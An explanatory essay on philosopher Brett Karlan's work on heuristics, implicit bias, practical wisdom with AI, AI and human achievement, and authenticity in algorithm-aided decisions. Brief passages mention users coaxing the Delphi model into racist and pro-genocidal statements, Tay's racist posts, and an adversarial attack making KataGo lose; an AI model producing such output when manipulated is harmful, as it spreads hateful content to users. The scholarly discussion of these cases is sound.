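# Brett Karlan: his career and his arguments about relying on AI

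## Training, university posts and early work on imperfect reasoners

Brett Karlan is an assistant professor of philosophy at Purdue University in Indiana. He works on epistemology (the study of knowledge, evidence and reasonable belief), ethics, cognitive science and artificial intelligence. Most of his early papers are in non-ideal epistemology, which asks how people with limited time, information and ability should reason. He has since asked the same question about people who rely on computers. In papers from 2023, 2024 and 2025, he asked whether superhuman machines devalue human achievement, whether algorithms lead people to act against their own values, and whether anyone has a right to an explanation of an automated decision.

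### Career

Karlan took bachelor's degrees in philosophy and neurobiology at the University of Iowa, according to his staff page, Purdue University's *Brett Karlan*. He received his doctorate in philosophy from Princeton University in June 2020, according to an author page, Carnegie Council's *Brett Karlan*. That year he became a postdoctoral fellow in the Department of History and Philosophy of Science at the University of Pittsburgh. He worked in the philosopher Colin Allen's lab until September 2022, as the university's news site Pittwire reported, and then took a second postdoctoral post at Stanford University's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society. He then joined Purdue.

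### When a shortcut is the best reasoning available

In the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began to document systematic errors in human judgement. They traced the errors to heuristics, reasoning shortcuts that work well in some settings but not in all. Many who read their work concluded that people are deeply irrational. In *Reasoning with heuristics*, Karlan (2021) accepts that the errors are real but rejects this conclusion.

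Karlan contrasts heuristics with what he calls ideal rules of reasoning, such as logical deduction, reasoning with probabilities, and inference to the best explanation. Someone who follows ideal rules considers all the relevant evidence, while someone who uses a heuristic ignores part of it or replaces a hard question with an easier, related one. He argues that heuristics often make limited reasoners as rational as they can be, because heuristics often give them the most accurate conclusions they can reach and accuracy is the good that matters most in this kind of reasoning.

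People make mistakes when they try to follow an ideal rule, so a heuristic should be compared with the rule as they would actually follow it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a nurse must repeatedly decide which of two patients is the more urgent case, and that she has twenty facts about each. Weighing all twenty flawlessly would give the right answer 95% of the time. But she slips in 40% of cases, and after a slip her answer is no better than a coin toss. Her accuracy is then 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.77. If the single most informative fact points to the right patient 82% of the time, and she never misreads it, she will be right more often using that fact alone than trying to weigh all twenty, although perfect weighing would be more accurate than either.

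In the same example, the better method depends on the nurse's circumstances. If she slipped in fewer than about 29 cases in 100, full weighing would become the better method. If she moved to a ward where the telling fact pointed the right way only 60 times in 100, she ought to drop the shortcut. Karlan calls her position on the original ward a "local rational maximum", meaning that she is doing the best she can, although a better result exists that she can't reach.

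The evidence that real people are often in this position is mixed. Most people who have heard of Munich but not of Dortmund will correctly judge that Munich is larger. Karlan counts this as good guessing rather than good belief formation, because anyone who could look up the populations should do so. He also notes that attempts have failed to replicate a famous result in which investors beat professional money managers by picking companies they recognised. He gives more weight to the evidence for a heuristic called Take the Best, whose user compares options two at a time and stops at the first good reason to prefer one. Take the Best outperformed six rival methods at predicting facts about cities, and did better at medical diagnosis than methods that use more information.

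Karlan's favourite model is the economist Xavier Gabaix's "sparse max", in which a reasoner attends to a few relevant variables and solves a simplified version of the problem. Karlan cites the finding that this model predicts what people do better than models of full calculation. That finding is evidence about how people think, but it doesn't show how often they are right. Evidence of their accuracy comes from other experiments in the same tradition, on perception, betting and planning.

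A person can do their best and still perform poorly. Karlan gives the example of a host too impaired to tell gin from gasoline, who may have an excuse for what he pours but has achieved nothing. Karlan argues that heuristics are different because, in ordinary surroundings, they lead people to the truth often enough for their purposes. He adds a test from moral philosophy, based on what an adviser would recommend if she reasoned perfectly and knew a person's limits. She would tell the person to keep things simple rather than use her own methods. Economists have a related result, the theory of the second best, which holds that the best option may have features that the best *attainable* option should lack.

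This puts him at odds with psychologists who want to replace the traditional standards of rationality, and with the philosopher Adam Morton, who wanted to give up the idea of rationality altogether. Karlan keeps the old standards to measure how far people fall short. Without them, he argues, nobody could say what goes wrong in bad reasoning, and we would lose much of our practice of praise and blame. Morton's other objection is harder to answer: only someone cleverer than the reasoner can tell which shortcut suits which situation. The imaginary adviser knows that the nurse has changed wards, but the nurse may not. Karlan replies that cognitive scientists are working out which strategies suit limited minds, but a person still has to recognise the situation she is in. That skill is central to his later work on machines.

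### Why implicit attitudes resist evidence

*The Rational Dynamics of Implicit Thought* (Karlan 2021) discusses attitudes that people seem to hold despite their stated convictions. This material formed the core of Karlan's Princeton dissertation, which Thomas Kelly, Grace Helton and Gideon Rosen examined.

Karlan's central case is John, who sincerely says that women and men are equally suited to work at his company but usually hires the man when candidates are similar. Evidence that women do good work does not change his behaviour. Psychologists explain such behaviour by positing an implicit attitude, but philosophers disagree about what implicit attitudes are. On one account, John's mind merely associates men with work and women with home, and an association cannot respond to reasons. Karlan defends the belief view, on which John has a second belief, absorbed from his culture, that contradicts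 the one he professes.

Some experiments favour the belief view. People revise their implicit impression of how trustworthy a face is when they receive new information that is believable and revealing. But beliefs are supposed to change with the evidence and implicit attitudes often do not, which is an obvious problem for the view. In one study, arguments for affirmative action left subjects with more implicit bias against Black candidates than before. In another, reading that it is wrong to think of all Muslims as terrorists increased anti-Muslim attitudes.

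Defenders of the belief view usually reply that the mind keeps its beliefs in separate stores, or fragments, which need not agree. The philosopher David Lewis reported that he had believed a Princeton street ran east–west, that the nearby railway ran north–south, and that the two were parallel. Joseph Bendana and Eric Mandelbaum take the idea furthest, arguing that a person opens a new fragment in every new environment, such as one for Spain and another for the Madrid airport. Karlan objects that this explains too little. If an attitude changes in response to evidence on Monday but not on Tuesday, the theory implies that there were two attitudes but doesn't explain why only one of them changed.

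Karlan proposes looking at how beliefs interact with feelings and motives, not only at where the mind stores them. In explicit wishful thinking, a person who wants something to be true avoids or explains away the evidence against it. Karlan suggests that the same thing happens implicitly. For example, a white man might implicitly believe that Black men are lazy, feel hostility towards them, and think of himself as a good person. The hostility threatens his good opinion of himself, and the belief relieves that threat because it seems to justify the hostility. He therefore has a motive to discount evidence against the belief, so the attitude can be a genuine belief and still be very hard to change.

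If this is right, a newly formed attitude should be easier to change than an old one, since it has not had time to join such a network. Experiments have found this, and also that children's implicit attitudes are at first more sensitive to evidence than adults' are. These findings fit Karlan's account, but they don't favor it over the view that implicit attitudes are mere associations, since someone who holds that view would also expect a new association to be weaker than an old one. Comparing equally old attitudes, only some of which protect self-esteem, would be more informative.

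Karlan admits that implicit wishful thinking also handles some cases poorly. Members of minority groups sometimes have negative implicit attitudes towards their own group, which do not flatter them. And John's view of himself as a fair man should push him to abandon his bias rather than protect it. For these cases, Karlan falls back on a moderate version of fragmentation, with a small number of stores. He describes the whole account as a sketch that awaits empirical work.

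### Practical wisdom about machines

Karlan began working on AI at Pittsburgh, where Allen directed a project on how people work with intelligent machines. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's grant page for the project, *Practical Wisdom and Intelligent Machines*, lists a budget of $233,687 and a term of July 2020 to June 2023. The project's main philosophical product is an article by Karlan and Allen (2022), *Engineered wisdom for learning machines*. It opens with a death in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car driving itself at night hit a woman crossing the road with her bicycle. The car's software never recognised her as a pedestrian. The employee who was supposed to supervise the car had mostly been looking at her phone and swerved too late.

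Karlan and Allen write about algorithm-aided decisions, which a person still makes but with substantial help from an algorithm's output. They argue that people who make such decisions need practical wisdom, which they define as a body of knowledge, understanding and skill for finding truths and making better decisions in some domain. Its two main components are breadth of knowledge and metacognitive awareness, which means grasping one's own limits and those of the surroundings, and being able to choose a strategy that fits them. The nurse faced the same problem, and Karlan and Allen draw on the research about choosing between strategies that Karlan had used for heuristics. They think a person can have more or less wisdom, can have it in one domain and lack it in another, and can acquire it by training, so it is not an ideal that only a sage could reach.

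Karlan and Allen apply the idea to two weaknesses of deep neural networks, the many-layered programs behind most recent AI. The networks can be brittle, so that a change too small for anyone to see can lead an image classifier to label a photograph of a panda a gibbon. They are also opaque, meaning that the people who rely on them cannot inspect or understand how they reach their outputs. A loan officer may have no way of telling that a network turned down an applicant because of race. Forbidding the network to use race does not solve the problem, since it can often infer race from other data. Karlan and Allen's wise loan officer knows that such programs can discriminate, and takes a second look when one rejects a minority applicant. They also value explainable AI, methods that add an intelligible account of an output to an opaque model. The account must suit its audience, so a live display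 of every numerical weight in the network would help nobody.

The user's wisdom helps less when she can't check the answer. Anyone can see that the panda is not a gibbon, but the loan officer can't see who will repay, so she may know that the program is biased in general without knowing which of its rejections are mistaken. Vigilance also has limits, as the Uber employee's phone use suggests. Karlan and Allen partly address these problems by asking for wisdom from everyone involved. They argue that Uber's engineers should have planned for a supervisor who grows bored and trusting after hours of uneventful driving, and that programmers should test their code under the conditions that users will meet. Marketing departments should stop calling an algorithm "safe" as if safety did not depend on how people use it; Pittwire quotes Karlan's complaint that such material "essentially becomes a handbook"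 for customers. Sometimes a simple statistical model would do the job, and the wise choice is not to use a neural network. Karlan and Allen offer all this as a proof of concept, and leave it to psychologists and engineers to find out whether people can learn such wisdom in a safe test environment and then apply it outside.

In *Money can't buy you morality*, an April 2022 article for Carnegie Council, Allen and Karlan apply these ideas to Delphi, a neural network that the Allen Institute for AI (no relation to Colin Allen) released in October 2021. Its makers had paid online workers to judge everyday moral situations and trained the network on those judgments. Delphi rated spending $15 on one's children's Christmas presents as reasonable, $15,000 and even $15 million as okay, and $15 billion as unacceptable. An early version rated violently mashing potatoes to feed one's children as wrong.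 Users also got it to produce racist and pro-genocidal statements.

Allen and Karlan's stronger charge is that Delphi's makers could have foreseen its silly outputs, which alone would not prove much against a research prototype. In 2016, Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay within a day after it posted racist and sexist messages. Allen and Karlan also accuse the researchers of ignoring two decades of scholarship on whether machines should learn morality "top-down", from ethical theories, or "bottom-up", from examples. Delphi's makers chose the bottom-up route without discussing the arguments that neither is enough alone. In the terms of the longer article, they lacked both breadth of knowledge and a sense of its limits.

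In *Quantum of Wisdom*, a book chapter from the same year, Allen and Karlan apply the framework to AI that runs on quantum computers, a technology that barely exists. Reading out a quantum computer's state disturbs it, so after a car crash investigators might find it physically impossible to recover what the car's computer had been doing. That would make it more opaque than an ordinary neural network. Testing would also be harder, because few people would have access to the machines and simulations on ordinary computers would be too slow to show how they behave in real time. Allen and Karlan acknowledge that all this is speculative. The chapter is more useful for its answer to the general objection that drivers get by without understanding engines. They agree, citing work on heuristics, that rules of thumb are a rational way to save mental effort. But they reply that the safest drivers have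 pushed a car past its limits somewhere harmless, know when the tyres will lose their grip, and can tell when they are in a situation that their practice did not cover.

The first grant also paid for meetings, including the Center for Philosophy of Science's *Machine Wisdom Workshop 2* (2022) in Pittsburgh, which Karlan helped to organise after an online workshop in 2021. One of the speakers in Pittsburgh, the psychologist Igor Grossmann, has since written *Imagining and building wise machines* with Johnson, Karimi and colleagues. They want to give the AI itself the metacognition that Karlan and Allen ask of the people around it.

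Karlan and Allen have continued to work together. According to the notice for a lecture by Karlan (2025), *Reflective Equilibrium as a Method of Inquiry in Technology Ethics*, they are co-primary investigators on an active Templeton grant about group rationality, especially in groups that combine humans and AI systems. According to the project page, Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Philosophical Foundations of Group Rationality*, the project seeks a single account of rationality that would cover groups of cells, animals, people and machines. One of its questions is whether a group can decide rationally when its members are irrational. The plan is for two initial papers, one on designing systems that join people and machines, and eventually a book.

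## Superhuman AI and the value of human achievement

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 at Go, a board game that is much harder for a computer than chess. Lee retired in 2019. He said that even if he became the world's best player, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". In *Human Achievement and Artificial Intelligence*, Karlan (2023) asks whether that is a good reason to despair. Lee may also have left for political reasons, but Karlan cares more about the complaint than about Lee's motives, since many people spend years on skills that machines now have or soon will.

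Karlan finds the complaint weak if it means that nobody can be the best any more or that AI makes achievements too easy. He takes it more seriously as a worry that people will stop doing some valuable things. He is most troubled that only the well-off may get to do them.

### What makes something an achievement

Karlan takes most of his theory from the philosopher Gwen Bradford, who in her 2015 book *Achievement* describes an achievement as a process that ends in an outcome. Someone who takes a helicopter to the summit of Everest ends up in the same place as someone who climbs it, but only the climber has achieved something. Bradford adds that the process must be difficult and that the person must competently cause the outcome, which for her means having enough justified true beliefs about it. Karlan prefers to define competence by a person's abilities, but he says little about competence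 because, on Bradford's theory, an achievement's value comes from its difficulty. She imagines two novelists who write equally good books, one easily and the other despite great personal and professional trouble. She thinks the one who struggled has achieved something more valuable.

Bradford explains this by perfectionism, the view that developing and exercising distinctively human capacities is good in itself. A harder task demands more of the rational will. Karlan also assumes perfectionism, but in a mild form on which such goods are one kind among several and we must weigh them against the rest. By this standard, Lee's career was a great achievement. In *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, Danaher and Nyholm (2020) reach a similar verdict for a different reason. They regard his 18 world titles as neither good nor bad for the world, but think the titles show excellences worth praising.

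The assumption also determines which losses count. If AlphaGo entered tournaments and took the prize money, professionals would suffer, but Karlan isn't concerned with that kind of harm. He doesn't count Lee's unhappiness either. In a footnote he admits that if achievements are valuable partly because people enjoy achieving them, despair about AI could destroy some of that value, even if the despair rests on a mistake. He rejects the view that enjoyment contributes to an achievement's value as implausibly subjective. Readers who don't share his perfectionism may want a fuller discussion of that view.

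### The chance to be the best

Lee's words suggest he minded losing the chance to be the best Go player, human or machine. Karlan thinks being the best is worth something, but not much. If the universe contained only five Go players, all bad, the best of them would have little to be proud of. And if two superb players played a long series of games and one always won narrowly, nearly all the value would lie in the games rather than in the winner's rank.

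Karlan also doubts that AlphaGo belongs in the ranking. Go is not difficult for a program that can play millions of games while a person plays tens or hundreds, and the program probably lacks the beliefs and reasons that competent action requires. Nobody thinks less of Usain Bolt because a fighter jet is faster. One could object that running is different, because people have always known that animals were faster but thought that only humans could reason in this way. Karlan replies that, under perfectionism, people should develop the capacities that are essential to human beings, whether or not anything else has them. Developing our rational will would still be worthwhile if we discovered aliens who had the same capacity.

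Karlan's example of the aliens supports his argument better than his comparison with a jet. The jet comparison would fail if a sufficiently complicated machine became an agent, which Karlan allows might happen one day, but the aliens are already agents. Neither example covers the records of games, which Karlan counts among the things that make high-level Go valuable because people study them for their beauty and strategy. A student of strategy may now learn more from a machine's games than from Lee's. If so, the records of Lee's games have lost some of their value, even if his playing has not.

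### Whether AI makes achievements too easy

Danaher and Nyholm worry that automating paid work creates an "achievement gap". They judge an achievement by the value of its output, the person's causal contribution, the effort and stress involved, and how voluntary it was. They argue that automation tends to reduce the value of what workers produce, the effort they put in and their part in the result. When a machine takes over part of a job, the people who remain may supervise it, maintain it or follow its instructions. Engineers who design a car for machines to build keep the creative part, while workers who build a car designed by an algorithm are left with the physical labour. Karlan finds a similar worry in Wang's 2021 article on cognitive enhancement, where Wang suggests that AI tutors or brain implants could make hard things easy and so less valuable.

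Karlan's main reply is that people are rarely near the limit of what they can do. If an AI tutor makes today's top level of Go easy to reach, the best players will surpass it. Gymnastics is still hard, even though today's vaults are far more difficult than those of the 1940s.

Karlan takes his evidence from chess. Computers have dominated the game for more than twenty years, yet grandmasters still play one another for large prizes, and openings they adopted from the machines have led to more complicated play. Karlan also cites record registrations at the largest chess website, but that figure dates from 2020, when lockdowns left many people looking for something to do online, and a game can become popular without people achieving more in it. The openings are better evidence, because they show experts learning from machines and continuing to play. Karlan's remarks on speed chess are less reassuring.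 He suggests that players turn to faster games when classical chess goes stale, for instance because of too many draws. He takes this as a sign that people will always find a related skill to work on, but it sounds like what would happen if the best players *were* getting close to a limit.

He also argues against the link between difficulty and value. The philosopher Sukaina Hirji imagines a brother and sister in Elizabethan England, both gifted poets. Society gives the brother every opportunity, and he writes great poems. The sister has to write around her domestic duties, and her poems are worse. If difficulty adds value, her struggle should make up for some of what her poems lack. Karlan thinks a perfectionist should say nearly the opposite, since the sexist society wronged her by keeping her from developing her gift. He adds the case of a being that springs into existence in a swamp with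 a virtuoso's skill, walks on stage three seconds later, and plays a very difficult Paganini concerto without a mistake. It has never practised or struggled, but Karlan considers the performance a real achievement, so difficulty can't be necessary for achievement.

The swamp violinist undermines one of Karlan's reasons for leaving AlphaGo out of the ranking, which was that Go is easy for it. If an effortless performance can be an achievement, his case against AlphaGo must rest entirely on its lack of beliefs and reasons. Bradford could also reply that the concerto is difficult to play, even for someone who never had to practise it. Hirji's poets are a safer example, but they show only that difficulty doesn't always add value. When it does, a machine that removes the difficulty could remove some of that value.

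### When people stop doing the thing at all

Karlan accepts that machines might also threaten achievement in some domains by doing things in people's place. In Go, this would happen mainly if enough players became discouraged, as Lee did, and gave up, regardless of what philosophers told them. The threat to science is greater. AlphaFold, another DeepMind program, predicts a protein's folded shape from its amino acid sequence, a task that used to take skill and ingenuity. The skill may be as worthwhile as ever, for the same reason that sprinting is, but universities pay molecular biologists because their work is useful. Once a program does the useful part, Karlan expects protein folding to become a game that people could play for its own sake, without being paid.

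Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, questions how much such cases prove. He argues that automation may create opportunities for achievement as well as remove them, and that Danaher and Nyholm have not shown that it will remove more opportunities than it creates. He also thinks they misdescribe some of the losses. One of their examples is an Amazon warehouse worker who collects orders along a route planned by an algorithm and dares not second-guess it. Scripter finds this a curious example of a threatened achievement. He argues that workers who become subservient to a machine lose autonomy, the ability to decide freely through their own rational agency.

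Scripter is right about the warehouse, but the biologist's case is different. She may be just as free in her next job as in her last, but she has lost the chance to do something difficult that she was good at. Karlan also claims displacement only in particular domains, so he does not need to show that opportunities will shrink overall.

In the most extreme case Karlan considers, neural networks make all the significant discoveries in a field, perhaps by finding patterns across hundreds of dimensions that no person could see, and people only maintain the networks. He called this "still a science fiction scenario" but added that it might not be far away.

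A case to compare it with soon arose in mathematics. The invariant subspace problem concerns operators, which are rules that move the points of a space linearly. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions, every operator maps some line into itself. For decades mathematicians had asked whether something similar holds in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the most important kind for mathematical physics. The problem was whether every bounded operator, one that cannot stretch things without limit, maps some closed subspace other than zero and the whole space into itself. On 2 December 2026 the AI company Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, which proves that the answer is no. According to *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Claude built an operator from simpler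 ones on larger and larger finite spaces, then showed that assuming it has an invariant subspace leads to a contradiction. A computer checked the proof in the formal language Lean. Go Check Yourself repeated the check separately in *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) and confirmed that the formal statement matches the original question.

The division of labour was close to the one Karlan imagined. An internal research model found the proof on 14 November, and Anthropic's researchers read it, confirmed it and worked with Claude on the presentation. But this was one discovery, and Karlan's scenario concerns all the important ones in a field. The same month, in a more even partnership, a mathematician at the company announced that he had solved a famous problem with Claude's help (ABC News, *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy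 Grail of math problems*, 2026). Neither result is evidence about the kind of displacement Karlan expects from AlphaFold, which depends on whether institutions keep paying people for a skill. Hiring in mathematics departments over several years would be better evidence of that.

The case does show a difference between mathematics and Go. In 2013 Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof that the answer to the problem was yes. Others soon found a gap, and the pair withdrew the paper, but in 2016 they published what Matemáticas y sus fronteras calls a valuable idea from the work. On Karlan's view, nothing Claude did makes their effort less skilful or less worthwhile. But no one can now be the first to settle the question, whereas a sprinter can still win a race while a jet flies over the track. Being first matters more in research than being the best does in Karlan's discussion of Go, so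 his comparison with the sprinter is less comforting for mathematicians than for Go players.

### Who gets to achieve

Karlan thinks the main threat comes from inequality. Great achievements usually take training, and training takes money and time. If AI improves training, and the people who can afford the best training are also the most likely to have the best AI, they will pull further ahead. Two players may try equally hard, but the one with the AI will end up like the brother in Hirji's example. Karlan expects more fields to become like motorsport, where young drivers can't succeed without a large investment. He expects the worst effects where AI helps a great deal and success means doing better than other people, as in Go and competition for graduate school places. Part of his argument depends on AI tending to widen existing inequalities, which he thinks the evidence shows it does.

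This seems to conflict with his earlier view that rank adds little to an achievement. If it matters little who the best player is, it is unclear why it should matter that the best players are rich. Karlan's answer concerns people below the top ranks. Those without the right background will get no encouragement to spend years on the game, so they will never develop the capacities that a perfectionist thinks everyone should develop. He admits that Go is not the most important thing a person could do, but he sees no reason why any valuable activity should belong to "a special monied class".

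Karlan considered chess as a counterexample, since anyone with access to a chess website can train with a superhuman program. For this to happen elsewhere, he argued, most people must be able to obtain the technology, and it must bring people from different backgrounds closer together. He doubted that Go would meet these conditions. AlphaGo needed far more computing power than a chess program, and AI companies have an incentive to keep control of their products and charge for them. He wrote that he would be "very surprised" to see free copies with anything like AlphaGo's computing power in the near future.

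In fact, such programs were available before his paper came out. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) lists several open-source programs that use AlphaGo's methods, and describes two of them, ELF OpenGo and KataGo, as superhuman. ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. KataGo then beat ELF OpenGo, and *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) calls it the strongest Go program available to the public. (That paper describes an attack designed to make KataGo lose, so Lee's undefeatable entity has weaknesses after all.)

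Karlan was wrong to treat computing power as a measure of strength. ELF OpenGo trained for two weeks on about 2,000 graphics processors, the chips used for most AI computation, or roughly 28,000 processor-days. Wu (2019) reports in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that KataGo surpassed it after 19 days on fewer than 30 processors, or a little over 500 processor-days. By 2022 KataGo's developers had trained it for more than 15,000 processor-days, but players can download the result without repeating the training. Commercial incentives did not prevent strong programs from being released for free either. Wu worked at a trading firm, Jane Street, and volunteers donated the computing time for another free program, Leela Zero.

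So Go now largely meets the condition about access. According to *The cost of passing* (2022), many of the tools people use to analyse their games run on KataGo. But free programs may not narrow the gap between rich and poor players, because a child with a good teacher, a fast computer and free afternoons may get more out of KataGo than a child with only a phone. One could test this by comparing how much players from different backgrounds have improved since strong programs became free.

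Karlan was even more doubtful about free access to the networks that help scientists, and he has a better case there. The model that solved the invariant subspace problem was internal to Anthropic, so mathematicians elsewhere could not have used it to look for the proof, although anyone can now read it.

### Empathy and practical capacities

Karlan returns to human capacities in "Practical capacities, empathy, and human-centered artificial intelligence", chapter 26 of Perry and Cameron's *Empathy and Artificial Intelligence*, which Cambridge University Press scheduled for September 2026. "Human-centred" is a common but vague label for AI research. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, Karlan argues that it should mean putting human well-being at the centre of how people develop and use AI. He proposes to make this more precise by looking at people's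 practical capacities, and he uses empathy as a test case by examining recent favourable accounts of empathetic AI.

On this approach, it matters both whether a chatbot comforts a lonely person and whether that person remains able to understand and comfort others. Other contributors to Perry and Cameron's book take up the same issue. Shastry, Fernandes and Gray call their chapter "Empathic AI will undermine human kindness", while Landes and Everett want AI to develop human empathy instead of replacing it. Karlan's example of protein folding suggests one way replacement could happen. Biologists could lose the skill of working out how proteins fold because a program met the need for it, without anyone deciding that the skill was worthless. Likewise, people who can always turn to a patient chatbot may ask less of their friends.

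## Algorithms and decisions that go against one's own values

People who leave part of a decision to a machine may choose something that conflicts with their values and never find out. In *Authenticity in algorithm-aided decision-making*, Karlan (2024) argues that opaque algorithms make this more likely. He asks what goes wrong for the person making the decision, whereas philosophers who write about biased algorithms often focus on the people affected by it, such as job applicants.

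### Authenticity and autonomy

Karlan follows the philosopher David Brink in defining authenticity as acting on ideals that a person "reflectively and sincerely accepts at the time of the action". Prudence, by contrast, also requires people to consider the ideals they will hold later. Karlan imagines a philosopher who believes in the academic life and dislikes what corporate lawyers do for the rich, but applies to law school for the money and prestige. Even if nothing else were wrong with this decision, he would have been untrue to himself. Karlan considers only explicit commitments about important matters, since minor choices, such as between chocolate and vanilla ice cream, rarely involve anyone's values.

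Autonomy, which Scripter thinks the Amazon warehouse workers lose, differs from authenticity because it concerns whether people decide freely. The would-be lawyer is autonomous but inauthentic, because he acts against his ideals without being forced to. Someone forced to do what he believes in anyway is authentic but not autonomous. Much of the debate about algorithms concerns autonomy, and Karlan thinks it misses cases in which people choose freely but against their own values.

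### The hiring manager and the doctor

Karlan's main example is Hallie, a hiring manager at a large technology company. She wants to find a qualified person for a junior job and to treat all applicants fairly. She receives more than 250 applications, and a résumé filter selects 15 based on signs of success in education and past jobs. She interviews six people, and the one she hires does well.

Hallie has kept her commitment to finding someone qualified, but probably not her commitment to fairness. In experiments with identical résumés, employers responded more often to names that sound white and male, and Karlan argues that filtering software has not ended this pattern and may make it worse. If the filter rejected equally qualified people because of something irrelevant to the job, the search was unfair. Hallie sincerely wanted a fair search, so her decision was inauthentic, although she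 doesn't know it.

In another version of the case, Hallie has doubts about the filter but can't question it, and the company that sells it says its workings are a business secret. She is short of time, so she uses it anyway. Karlan compares this with a version in which a human assistant does the initial screening. Hallie notices that the chosen applicants have white-sounding names and degrees from elite private colleges. When she asks why, the assistant talks about wanting the "right kind of people", and she refuses to use the list. People can ask one another for reasons and hold one another responsible for bad advice. Karlan argues that nobody can do this with current machine learning, so relying on the filter makes it harder for Hallie to act on her values.

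The comparison is too favorable to human advisers. Hallie notices the pattern in the assistant's choices before she asks about them, and she could have looked at the filter's choices too. The assistant then admits to a prejudice, but many assistants would be more like John, from Karlan's work on implicit attitudes, who sincerely believes he is fair but usually hires the man. If Hallie asked John for his reasons, he would talk about qualifications.

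Karlan also imagines a version of Hallie who doesn't care about fairness. She agrees with the assistant about the right kind of people to hire, and she hires someone competent. Her decision is authentic because it matches her values, but Karlan sees nothing good in it. The case counts against the idea that authenticity is valuable in itself, but he needs only the weaker claim that people have good reason to want their decisions to fit their values.

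In his medical example, a doctor named Dahlia has an incapacitated patient whose family she cannot reach. She consults a patient preference predictor, a proposed program that would estimate a patient's wishes from medical and demographic facts, and it predicts that the patient would want aggressive treatment. Dahlia cares deeply about her patients' rights and worries about having so little information, but she goes ahead and saves the patient's life. When the patient wakes, she says she would rather have avoided the painful and expensive complications she now faces.

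Karlan thinks that Dahlia violated the patient's autonomy, though she may not be to blame, and that her decision was inauthentic. One could reply that she was true to her values, since she did all she could to find out what the patient wanted. Karlan rejects this because Dahlia could reasonably feel lingering regret, even though she couldn't have known that the prediction was wrong. But a driver who hits a child through no fault of her own will also feel terrible regret, and nobody would call her untrue to her values. Dahlia's regret may show only that she cares about what happened to her patient.

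The same objection applies to the original Hallie, who arguably acted on her ideal of fairness and failed to achieve it. If every such failure makes a decision inauthentic, an honest mistake in reading a map could as well. Karlan has a better case against the Hallie who suspected the filter and used it anyway, because she knowingly took a risk with something she cared about.

### What raises the risk

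According to Karlan, people are most likely to make inauthentic decisions when they know little about opaque algorithms and get a moderate amount of help from one on a complex problem. Someone who consults only books and friends avoids this risk because she uses no algorithm. At the other extreme, someone who supervises a high-speed trading program decides so little herself that it is unclear whether her values are involved.

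Hallie's case has all four features. The filter picks the 15 applicants, but she picks the six and the person she hires. She can't see how the filter weighs a degree against a previous job, because the program is too complicated or the seller keeps it secret. Comparing 250 careers is hard, which is why she wanted help. She also hasn't seen the audits in which some résumé filters scored badly on fairness. Karlan adds that technical knowledge may not be enough. If a filter learns from the people who have succeeded at a company, Hallie also needs to know who had a chance to work there.

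Karlan admits that the features overlap, since complexity matters largely because it makes people rely more on the algorithm. Hallie's reliance may also be more than moderate. The filter rejected at least 235 applicants, about 94% of the total, without her seeing them, and these are the people she may have treated unfairly. Their cases seem closer to that of the trading program, where Karlan finds it unclear whether authenticity is at stake. He could answer that Hallie alone decided to use the filter.

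### Two searches with the same results

Karlan considers the case of Georgia, a graduate student in philosophy who is deciding whether to finish a dissertation chapter or study for the law school entrance exam. She wants to read a wide and representative range of views first. In one version, a group of law schools has secretly paid Google's parent company to favour articles that recommend law school. Georgia reads them and starts studying for the exam. In the other version, nobody has paid and the search engine just predicts what she will find useful, but she sees the same articles. Karlan judges her decision inauthentic when the law schools have paid. He doesn't want to say the same about the ordinary search, because so many everyday searches resemble it, and he expects the features of the decision to explain the difference.

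The two cases don't differ in how much Georgia relies on the search engine, what choice she faces or how little she knows about how the ranking works. The secret payment is one more thing hidden from her, but how the ordinary ranking works is hidden from her too. Karlan's definition of authenticity doesn't separate the cases either, because Georgia wanted a representative sample and the articles are equally unrepresentative whether or not anyone paid for them.

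The problem also weakens what Karlan says about a rival theory, that authenticity means fulfilling one's life goals. On that theory, both searches may lead Georgia away from the contemplative life that suits her, so there may be no deep difference between them. Karlan says this gives anyone who thinks ordinary searches are harmless a reason to doubt the theory, but they would have the same reason to doubt his own.

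The obvious explanation is that the law schools manipulated Georgia, but Karlan doesn't want to call this a loss of autonomy, because the articles still give her real reasons to weigh. He could instead add to her values a commitment to not being secretly steered, which most people who look for advice share. If Georgia explicitly holds that commitment, the paid search violates it and the ordinary one doesn't. The paid search would then be worse because of what she values, not because of any of the four features. The ordinary search would still conflict with her wish for a representative sample, so Karlan should probably accept that it is somewhat inauthentic too.

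*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2025) gives another reason to worry about the ordinary case. It is about the programs that choose what people see on social media, where an undecided student might also look for advice. For Brown, authenticity includes understanding oneself and acting on desires that one endorses on reflection. In a simplified scoring rule Brown discusses, the probability that a user will share a post counts ten times as much as the probability that she will like it. A student who doesn't know this may take the posts she sees as a sign of what suits her. Brown also thinks recommendations can usefully prompt people to question who they are, as long as users can control the programs and find out why they are seeing something.

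### Abstaining, and algorithms that people can understand

The simplest remedy is to avoid opaque algorithms. Karlan recommends this when they bring little benefit, and he thinks Georgia should not settle such an important question with a quick search. But Dahlia has nothing else to rely on, and authenticity isn't always what matters most. If an algorithm stops a car from hitting a pedestrian, it hardly matters whether the driver's decision was authentic. A doctor can also use an opaque program to suggest possible diagnoses and then do the tests herself.

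Karlan thinks abstention is practically impossible in first-round hiring at large corporations. It looks possible for Hallie's one vacancy, because reading 250 résumés at two minutes each would take a little over eight hours. Some evidence suggests that the time would be well spent. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compares methods of finding candidates on a real recruitment platform. Recruiters who searched by hand produced lists that were fairer by gender than those from AI alone, and more deliberation made the results fairer. This evidence covers only one kind of bias on one platform, and people can also choose unfairly, as the case of Hallie's assistant shows.

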